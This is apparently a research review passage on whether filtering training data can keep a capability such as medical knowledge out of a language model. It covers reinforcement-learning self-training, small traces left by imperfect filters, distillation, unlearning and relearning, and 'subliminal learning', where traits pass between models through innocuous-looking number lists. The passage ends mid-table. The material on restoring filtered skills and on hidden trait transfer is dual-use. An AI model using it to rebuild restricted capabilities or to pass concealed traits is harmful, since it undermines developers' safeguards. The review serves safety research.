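Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early. After only 4 billion tokens of training, the model solved about 2% of a set of primary-school problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They suggest that sharpening is mostly a side effect of the usual practice of fine-tuning first, because the model has already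 seen good solutions to the same questions and has less to discover.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues trained base models with no intermediate fine-tuning stage in their mathematics experiments, and the original models still overtook the trained ones. The number of attempts may account for part of the difference, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. The pretraining data for the base models Yue and colleagues used may also have included many worked solutions. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported figures leave those out, which is another reason for caution.

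The results on harder problems bear most directly on filtering. Reinforcement learning helped much less on competition mathematics. Making the model four times larger raised its starting score but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining raised that gain considerably. The saved copies that solved more problems before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards.

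So self-training can improve a weak ability a lot if pretraining supplied enough relevant material. Filtering out most of that material should reduce both the model's initial ability and how much self-training can add. But a 2% success rate on the first attempt was enough for self-training to work, which suggests that a filter has to push a checkable skill very low to prevent self-training from improving it.

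### A skill that started at zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training can add abilities. Its test is based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. The prompt explained the language's rules.

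The experiments focused on puzzles in which the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, we can be fairly confident that its average success rate was below about one in 4,000.

Ordinary training, which rewarded only completely correct programs, produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the stricter reward, the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved nearly all of them.

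This counts as expansion. Partial credit let the selector choose among programs before any of them fully worked. It also provided more information than a pass or fail result, although nobody showed the model a solution.

The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial score rose a little but the number of complete solutions stayed at zero. In another experiment, the model practised on other kinds of puzzles before attempting the colour-sequence ones. Practice at recognising repeated patterns led to success, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers did not. The benefit came from a related skill rather than general experience with the game.

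Even a model with no measurable ability at a programming task may learn it through self-training if it can already program and a computer can score partial attempts. In that case, excluding examples of the task from the original training data would give little protection. Partial credit is much harder to automate in medicine, because a computer can't easily measure which of two wrong explanations of dry lips is closer to the truth.

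Longer training may also add abilities, though it is harder to tell why. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual on a wide mixture of tasks. Sun and colleagues cite its gains on letter-grid puzzles, where the original model did poorly, but note that such large mixtures make it hard to tell what caused an improvement. More steps alone aren't enough. In a follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), continuing one run caused programming scores to drop sharply, and the researchers had to reset parts of the training process to keep it improving. Verma's much shorter run doesn't test this approach, as Verma acknowledges.

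### Putting old skills together

Sharpening and expansion can be hard to separate because many new abilities are combinations of old ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training on the individual steps raises each to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. The training only sharpened steps the model could already do, but the model can now complete a task it almost never could before.

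This calculation assumes that the model knows how to combine the steps, and experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach that. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it can once the model has the separate skills. Similarly, in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the component skills before reinforcement learning solved 36.9% of unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for one fine-tuned directly on combined problems.

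*Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. After being given examples of two-part chains, a model learned through reinforcement learning to handle chains of three to five parts. A model with the same individual skills but no examples of chains didn't improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored below 3% on tasks that applied four text operations in a row. A warm-up on combined operations raised the score to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

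The starting success rate could explain much of this disagreement. If a model occasionally combines two skills correctly, training can reward those successes and build up to longer chains, but if it never does, pass-or-fail training has no successes to reward. The choice of practice tasks also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills didn't reliably teach the model to combine them.

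Some combinations are also easier to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. They later solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not practised, but they learned long, lopsided arrangements later than shallow, balanced ones. Sun and colleagues trained a model to simulate bouncing balls under separate conditions, such as a moving box or gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems with certain new pairs of conditions, up from almost none. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can join pieces of code, whereas mathematics often requires a new idea about how the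 pieces fit.

Both studies also tested problems that required a different kind of solution, and the models' scores on these stayed near zero in almost every case.

Whether a developer can exclude a skill by removing documents therefore depends on what the skill requires. If the skill is a chain of ordinary programming steps, the model still learns each step when documents describing the whole chain are removed, and someone who can check its outputs may be able to rebuild the skill. But practising the remaining skills won't supply facts that appear only in the removed documents, so a skill that depends on such facts can't be rebuilt that way.

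## How much trace of a capability must the training data leave?

Filters make mistakes, so the training data usually still contains at least a little material on the excluded subject. Whether self-training can build on this material depends on how much there is and what it contains. In the best-controlled experiment so far, simple material on a topic was enough at 1% of the training data but not at 0.1%, while more advanced material was enough even at 0.1%.

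### Arithmetic in zoos and schools

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The models had no other training data, so the researchers knew exactly what each one had been trained on.

Each problem starts as a network of quantities. The problem gives some of the numbers, and the rest can be calculated from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The number of these operations sets the difficulty. A program then turns the network into a story, for example about animals in several zoos or schools in several towns. The same calculation can appear in either story, but solving it takes a little knowledge of the setting. A school problem may mention the total number of schools in a town without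 explaining that this means the sum of its elementary schools, high schools and medical schools.

In the main experiment, the pretraining data contained zoo problems of every difficulty, from two operations to twenty, but only the easiest school problems, with two operations. The researchers made four versions of the data, with 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% school problems. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of every difficulty, half of them about schools. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

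With 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed. The models had learned the arithmetic from zoo problems but could not transfer it to schools, despite about 100,000 practice problems. With 1%, they learned to solve school problems with as many as twenty operations, although they had seen none with more than two in pretraining. Further experiments varied what the trace contained and how much the models practised on school problems:

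| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, easiest only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, easiest only | 50% | Strong, even with twenty operations |
| 1%, easiest only | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, easiest only | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 percentage points |
| 0.1%, all difficulties | 0% | Substantial transfer |

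In the last row, where the trace included problems of every difficulty, 0.1% was enough instead of 1%, even without practice on school problems. This is probably because longer problems show how the unstated facts about schools fit together. If the same is true of real subjects, a few documents that work through a subject in depth could undermine a filter more than a much larger number that mention it in passing.

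Recovery also depended on what the model practised. A model with a 1% trace of easy school problems improved little on school problems when it practised almost entirely on zoo problems. Training a filtered model on other subjects is therefore unlikely to restore the excluded one by accident. Someone has to ask the model about that subject, probably thousands of times, and be able to check its answers.

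On easier school problems, the models' correct solutions mostly followed patterns of calculation that also occurred in the zoo problems. On problems with more than ten operations, more of the patterns were new, especially in models that had seen enough school problems in pretraining. The models were therefore doing more than copying zoo solutions with the nouns changed.

The difference between 0.1% and 1% may reflect how often the models produced a correct solution to learn from, rather than a sudden understanding of schools somewhere in between. The researchers used GRPO with six attempts per problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem if all six fail. If a model solves school problems once in 100 attempts, about 6% of the practice problems produce at least one success, or some 6,000 over the whole run. If it solves them once in 100,000 attempts, only about six problems do. Both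 models would score close to zero on a single attempt, but the first would have thousands of successes to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar argument from theory, concluding that finding new solutions becomes exponentially harder when the starting model's pass@k is poor.

### Just beyond what the model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve harder problems than those it was pretrained on, which had two to ten operations. Within 128 attempts, the pretrained model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of it on different ranges of difficulty.

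Practice on problems the model had already mastered raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the same sharpening that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics and programming. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model almost never succeeded. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best, raising pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had hardly been able to solve before.

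A model may become able to solve a problem it can't solve today by practicing on slightly easier ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest retesting the model as it improves and moving on to harder problems, though they did not run that experiment. The approach needs a series of intermediate problems, which unrelated facts, such as the genders of French nouns, don't provide.

Models that had seen more difficult material in pretraining performed better after reinforcement learning, but those that had seen a moderate amount improved the most during it. In one case, where harder problems made up a fifth of the pretraining data, pass@128 on the most difficult test problems rose by more than 22 percentage points. A model trained on data with only some of a subject filtered out could also improve a lot with reinforcement learning, though it would probably still end up weaker than a model trained on everything.

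### How far the 1% figure carries

The researchers tested only a few shares, each ten times the one before, so the dividing line for the easy school problems could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. It could also move with a larger model or a longer run of reinforcement learning. These uncertainties make 1% unreliable as a safety threshold.

The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because all the models were trained on the same total amount of data. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% was about 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same amount would be 0.001%. If the absolute amount matters, a filter for a large model has to leave a share far smaller than 1%.

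Some other differences would make recovery easier for a real filtered model, and others would make it harder. A real model has been trained on text about thousands of related subjects, so it can guess more about the missing one than a model trained only on text about zoos. But medicine involves far more facts than a story about schools. The experiment also had a perfect checker, because a program generated every problem with its solution.

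A real model also learns general habits of reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking (abandoning a failed approach and returning to an earlier step). Gandhi and colleagues (2025) varied how much checking and backtracking a model's training text contained before the model began self-improvement. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) cites their work as evidence that current reinforcement learning may only sharpen existing abilities.

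Such habits may help explain why Qwen models respond much better to reinforcement learning than Llama models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe other work in which Llama models first received extra training on structured reasoning and then did about as well under reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Filtering out medicine would leave these habits almost untouched, because writing on every subject shows people checking their work and changing their minds. The filtered model could still learn efficiently from practice if it had some medical knowledge to start from.

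### Ten megabytes of French

GPT-2 is an early example of a large model learning from a trace. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages, so they were surprised that the model could translate a little French. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the data, roughly 500 times less than was normally used to train translation systems without translated examples.

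Some of this French appeared in English pages with a translation. One page gave the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its meaning in English. Others quoted a French speaker and explained the remark in brackets.

The researchers tested GPT-2 by putting a few example translations in the prompt. They scored its translations with *BLEU*, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's words and short phrases match a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 translating into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system of the time that had learned without translated examples.

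Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score to GPT-2's strong command of English. The model needed to recognise only some of the French to write a plausible English sentence, whereas translating into French required it to write in the missing language. Similarly, a model with a trace of medical knowledge might understand medical questions much better than it can answer them.

Ten megabytes is 0.025% of GPT-2's data, well below the 0.1% of easy school problems that was too little for the small arithmetic models. The two results don't conflict, because GPT-2 was 15 times larger and French shares an alphabet and many words with English. BLEU also gives credit for partly correct translations, while Zhang, Neubig and Yue required every step to be right. Radford and colleagues did no further training, so their scores show that a trace existed but not whether self-training could have strengthened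 it.

### How GPT-3 improved its French

Two years later, another OpenAI team did train models on their own translations, but with the GPT-3 family (Han, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2021, *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*). The team first had the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 translate a small set of sentences without any examples. They used these translations as examples in the prompts of smaller GPT-3 models, which then translated millions more sentences. Finally, they trained each smaller model on its own translations.

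In the next stage, *back-translation*, the model translates a genuine French sentence into English, and the researchers then train it to produce the original French from its translation. The English may contain mistakes, but a person wrote the French that the model learns to produce. The same process with the languages swapped teaches it to translate into English.

The scores for translating into French show how much each stage contributed:

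| Stage | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no further training | 1.2 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| After training on its own translations | 0.6 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| After initial back-translation | 7.9 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| After 40 more rounds of back-translation | 30.5 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The second row is closest to the plain loop, but it had no selector to judge quality. The largest of these models gained about eight points, and the smallest gained nothing, presumably because its own translations were too poor to learn from. Even this stage included some real French sentences, which the models practised translating into English.

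The big improvements came once the models were trained to produce French sentences written by people. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already knew French but had not learned to use it when translating from English. The larger models' results support this, since they gained 12 to 20 points from only two passes through the first back-translated data. The conclusion is less convincing for the smallest model, which went from almost no French to a score of 30 after many rounds and may well have learned much of its French from the new text.

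The best result, 42.1, came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and required more outside help. The model first learned from translations by the full GPT-3 instead of its own. Half the text used in its back-translation then came from a second large collection of real English and French. Without that collection, the score was 39.8.

This doesn't show that the loop could have given GPT-2 good French. GPT-3's training data was different and less strictly English, so its models probably started with much more than a trace of French. The loop also used about 20 million genuine French sentences for back-translation. Han and colleagues had separated these from their English versions, so during training the models saw a great deal of French but never a sentence paired with its human translation. The equivalent for a filtered model would be training it on a large collection of text about the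 excluded subject.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Models trained only on old text offer another way to study traces, because the date of a fact shows whether it belongs in the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but the model can still name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and it shows knowledge of the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

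Such leaks come from ordinary errors. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* traces two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications issued in series. The catalogue gave the year each series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

The same work tested several historical models on 1,744 events. Under strict marking, a model had to give the right year and another correct detail. The conversational version of talkie did so for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it. Under looser marking, which ignored the year, it passed on 53.3% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones, or about nine events. Talkie's developers had already found examples of leakage, so the strict score of zero did not mean that nothing had leaked.

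Low scores were also hard to interpret because the models recalled little even about events before their cutoffs, which they were supposed to know. The 1913 model's best strict score on such events was 6.2%. A model that recalls so few events from the bulk of its training data would probably show even less knowledge of a topic that appeared in a few stray documents.

How researchers elicit knowledge also makes a large difference. On events before 1931, talkie's strict score rose from 2.9% to 34.5% after its developers trained it to hold conversations. Some of the improvement could come from Claude, the modern model that took part in this training, but much of it is probably knowledge that the original model had and could not yet express as an answer. A trace may likewise look much smaller than it is until someone trains the model to answer questions.

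A simple filter can fail badly, as it did for one Chinese model. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a corpus of texts from before 1840 and initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty and dated his collected works to the sixth century. After rebuilding the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of later writing that the new filter had not used and found at least four books that were too recent, along with many modern notes. None of the tests on the finished model revealed this material.

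### What they can work out beyond the cutoff

So far, models trained on old text can work out very little of what came after their training cutoff. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years later. They put several working Python functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at a new problem.

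The models solved a few problems, and larger models did slightly better, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The Python came from the prompt, but Talkie seems to have learned that decoding means reversing the encoding.

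Models with the same design trained on modern web pages did far better, partly because those pages included code. Some of the gap may also reflect the many mistakes made by the software that scans old books. In Levine and colleagues' tests, training on scanned text was only 30% as effective as training on versions that people had transcribed.

Even a few correct programs in 100 attempts could start the loop, because a computer can check which ones are correct. The listing for a later version of the model, *talkie 1930 coder*, reports that it solved 4.5% of the problems in a test based on real software repairs after training on records of software agents solving programming tasks. The model did not produce those records itself, so the result shows how a model with almost no knowledge of programming can learn from new data, but doesn't show what it could have taught itself.

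### Reinforcement learning on a model from 1900

A brief search found no experiment that runs the self-training loop on a modern model whose developer filtered a subject such as medicine out of the training data, and compares the result with the same model trained on unfiltered data. The closest controlled test is the arithmetic models trained without school problems. Historical models are closer to real language, but their training introduces modern information in other ways.

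Levine and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make talkie follow instructions better, with a version of Claude scoring its answers. Talkie's average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. After this process, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in the style of modern list-based web articles. The scoring had rewarded modern writing, and the model acquired a style that its developers had tried to keep out.

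A more direct attempt to go beyond a cutoff uses GPT-1900, which Hla trained mainly on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes reinforcement learning in which the model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model's best score in this run was 0.58.

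That score is poor evidence of independent discovery. The prompt supplied observations that physicists had needed experiments to obtain. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* shows that the model had also received extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had proposed his explanation of the radiation from hot objects in 1900, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as the transformation of one element into another by 1903. The training data could have included texts on both, but it should not have included Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect.

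The training data for the standard version of GPT-1900 also included some general text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. That page describes a stricter version, trained only on earlier text, whose last stage is meant to be reinforcement learning. Comparing its answers before and after that stage would show more clearly whether reinforcement learning can lead a model to physics missing from the text it was trained on.

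## What changes when another model supplies the data?

A model in the self-training loop can learn only from its own outputs and from the selector's choices, which carry a few bits each. In distillation, a teacher model writes the training data, so it can state in full the knowledge that the student's developer filtered out. For example, a model trained without medical text might never explain dry lips correctly, however often someone samples from it. A teacher trained on health pages can explain them straight away, and the student only has to learn the explanation.

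A teacher model can supply ordinary text or its full set of next-token probabilities at every position, often called *soft labels*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, soft labels are 50,000 numbers per position instead of a single token. Someone who can only chat with the model gets the text, since getting the full probabilities usually requires access to the weights.

### More problems solved, however many attempts

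DeepSeek trained a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much stronger R1 model. Yue and colleagues found that this version solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. In their tests of reinforcement learning, by contrast, the original models overtook the trained versions as the number of attempts grew.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out what the teacher had added, using a smaller pair of models with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek's distilled version solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, and the original solved 56.7%. Doubling the original's attempts to 512 didn't help. The gap is only four problems out of 30, but the results on MATH-500 were similar.

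Kim and colleagues then trained another student with a different teacher, using only problems that the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original caught up when both had enough attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands what a model can do only when the teacher brings new knowledge. That may be right, but the amount of data or the difficulty of the problems could also explain the difference between the two students. DeepSeek's version learned from about 800,000 responses, and the other student learned from fewer than 30,000, all on problems the original model had solved at least once.

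Another of their experiments compares the loop with distillation directly. They fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of correct solutions:

| Source of the solutions | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No further training | 62.6% |
| The model itself | 63.4% |
| A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning | 74.2% |

The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8%, so its solutions passed on nearly all of its gains. One round of the plain loop produced almost no improvement on new problems. Ordinary text can therefore transfer an ability from a copy of a model that acquired it through long training to another copy.

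### Why skills can pass more easily than facts

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on this method. Qwen3's developers reported that it raised pass@64 in mathematics when reinforcement learning did not, but in other studies the original models matched the distilled ones when given enough attempts.

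Tang and Yang separated facts from skills by inventing facts that no model could deduce. Each fact was a random table that mapped pairs of digits to single digits. The skill was using the tables in branching calculations, where a model has to hold one result while computing another. The student models had already learned 20 tables and could do simple chains of calculations.

Students whose teacher had mastered branching calculations solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar branching patterns, compared with under 1% for students whose teacher had not. But when the teacher knew five extra tables, its students answered only 13% of simple questions about them. Similarly, on real questions, a student's score stayed at about 10% on a set of questions about 2026, even though its teacher could answer 85% of them, while a mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17% to 24%.

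The cause was largely the training objective. If p_S is the student's distribution and p_T is the teacher's, the usual method minimises the *reverse* KL divergence:

Σ p_S · log(p_S / p_T)

The *forward* version swaps the two:

Σ p_T · log(p_T / p_S)

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it does little to raise the probability of a token the student almost never produces. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 99% and the student gives it 0.1%, and both give the remainder to the same wrong token. A small training step with forward KL then raises the right token's score about 86 times as much as the same step with reverse KL. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

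Reverse KL mostly strengthens what the student already produces, so it shares the loop's main weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text behaves like forward KL and can add facts the student lacks. A data filter can't prevent this if the teacher knows those facts. Researchers reported in 2026 that even harmless-looking outputs from a guarded model can raise an open-weight model's ability in a restricted field.

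### A few dozen worked solutions

A teacher model may only need to get the student to solve problems occasionally. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails, but at a 5% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures about a third of the time. That is enough for the student to keep improving by training on its own attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they looked for mathematics problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger set. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the pass@256 scores were:

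| Model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With teacher's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the guided method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the original model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After guided training, the models solved 226 of them.

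As with KARL, some of those 226 were probably luck, because the original models might also have solved some of the problems with another 256 attempts. The drop in the total number of unsolved cases, from 538 to 350, is better evidence that the models could solve more problems, because the total also includes problems that went from solved to unsolved by chance.

The teacher's contribution is harder to determine because Cai and colleagues didn't test its solutions separately from the choice of practice problems, and Qwen3-8B made most of its gain without a teacher. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model, which was built for reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. If the test cut off its answers or failed to recognise their format, some of the gain may come from better-presented answers.

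Still, a model's failure in all of hundreds of attempts may offer little protection against it learning the task from a few examples by a capable teacher. These models had already learned a lot of mathematics, so a few dozen solutions could show them how to use it. A model that had never learned medicine would lack thousands of facts, too many for a few dozen explanations to supply.

### A student that leaves the hidden knowledge behind

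Distillation can also remove a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its ability to use Korean. For comparison, they trained another model on English alone.

They began with an idealised form of unlearning. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost the same. They also trained a new network with random starting weights to match those probabilities. Then they fine-tuned all three models on Korean. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, but the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster. They got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition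 and subtraction.

The formerly bilingual model had met the formal goal of unlearning almost perfectly, but its weights must have kept something useful for Korean.

Developers don't normally have a clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and trained new students to imitate the resulting models. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The distillation text included Korean, but on those passages the students learned to copy their teachers' uninformative predictions.

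In the earlier toy calculation, unlearning lowered c, a control shared by every fact, but left sᵢ, the strength of each learned fact, in the weights. A fresh student is trained only on the outputs. When c is close to zero, those outputs look the same whatever the values of sᵢ, so the student can't learn those values from them.

This works only if the teacher's suppression is thorough. If unlearning halves c, the teacher in that example still gives the right answer a probability of 13%, compared with 0.1% for a fact it never learned. A student that copies the full probabilities will learn that difference. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher able to solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and distillation then gave less protection.

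Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them through distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. α sets how much of the old weights to erase, from none at 0 to all at 1. The researchers then trained the damaged model to match the undamaged one until it had recovered at least 95% of the performance they wanted to keep, or had gone through the training data once.

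More damage made relearning harder but took more computation to repair. For Korean, a damage level of α = 0.2 gave noticeable protection, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, the method gave as much protection as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model, on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The method slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 5%, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original pretraining used.

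The choice of which weights to train matters because a new model can learn only what the old model's outputs express. A developer could therefore release a new model trained on the unlearned model's outputs instead of the unlearned model itself.

### What the full probabilities give away

A teacher model's outputs can carry information about examples the student never sees. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, had a small teacher network memorise points with randomly assigned labels, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. With three possible labels, students trained only on the labels got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while students trained on the teacher's full probabilities got about 50%. In some other experiments, students got all the held-out labels right.

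For example, if the teacher is a linear network with 1,600 weights, each exact output score provides one equation in 1,600 unknowns, so the scores for 1,600 suitable inputs determine all the weights. A student that works out the weights also gets everything the teacher memorised.

The teacher in these experiments had not suppressed anything, so the result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings. But it means a developer can't always keep knowledge from a student by leaving out the relevant questions. If the teacher can still answer them, its probabilities on other questions may convey some of the answers. Ordinary text conveys much less. When Behrens and Zdeborová sharpened the probabilities until they resembled plain labels, the students in one experiment no longer learned anything specific to the teacher. Reconstructing a large language model this way would also take vastly more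 data.

### A love of cats in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait to another model through apparently unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A prompt told the teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model and never saw the prompt about cats, yet it sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

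This seems to contradict the idea that a model's outputs carry only what it expresses. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect for preferences in models that also process images, and notes that harmful behaviour can also pass this way. But Cloud and colleagues did not find preferences passing between unrelated models through numbers. In a Qwen model, they found the effect for only four animals. In the language-model experiments, models passed on preferences and patterns of behaviour rather than bodies of knowledge, though in Cloud and colleagues' toy experiment, image classifiers passed on some ability to recognise handwritten digits.

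A shared starting point helps for a mathematical reason. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J measures how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing this direction with Δ gives

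Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument doesn't apply if the two models started from different weights. It also fits fine-tuned teachers better than prompted ones, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, although it may affect the model's internal activity in a way similar to fine-tuning.

Later studies reached different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Most experiments with open-weight models used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how many independent changes it can make. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they retrained the full model. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. After fine-tuning with a prompt that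 called it ChatGPT, one student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without that prompt, the figure was 13%, not far above the original 9%.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank. The effect was then strongest at the lowest ranks. With about 26,000 number lists, a student named the cat 3% of the time if they retrained all its weights, but 87% of the time if they trained only a rank-1 addition. Other ways of restricting changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, as did more varied data. Full retraining could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

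Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes, and that a general liking for cats may be a simple explanation for many small differences in the numbers. If so, medical knowledge should be much harder to pass on, because it consists of many separate facts.

A shared starting point turned out to be helpful but not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both:

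| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
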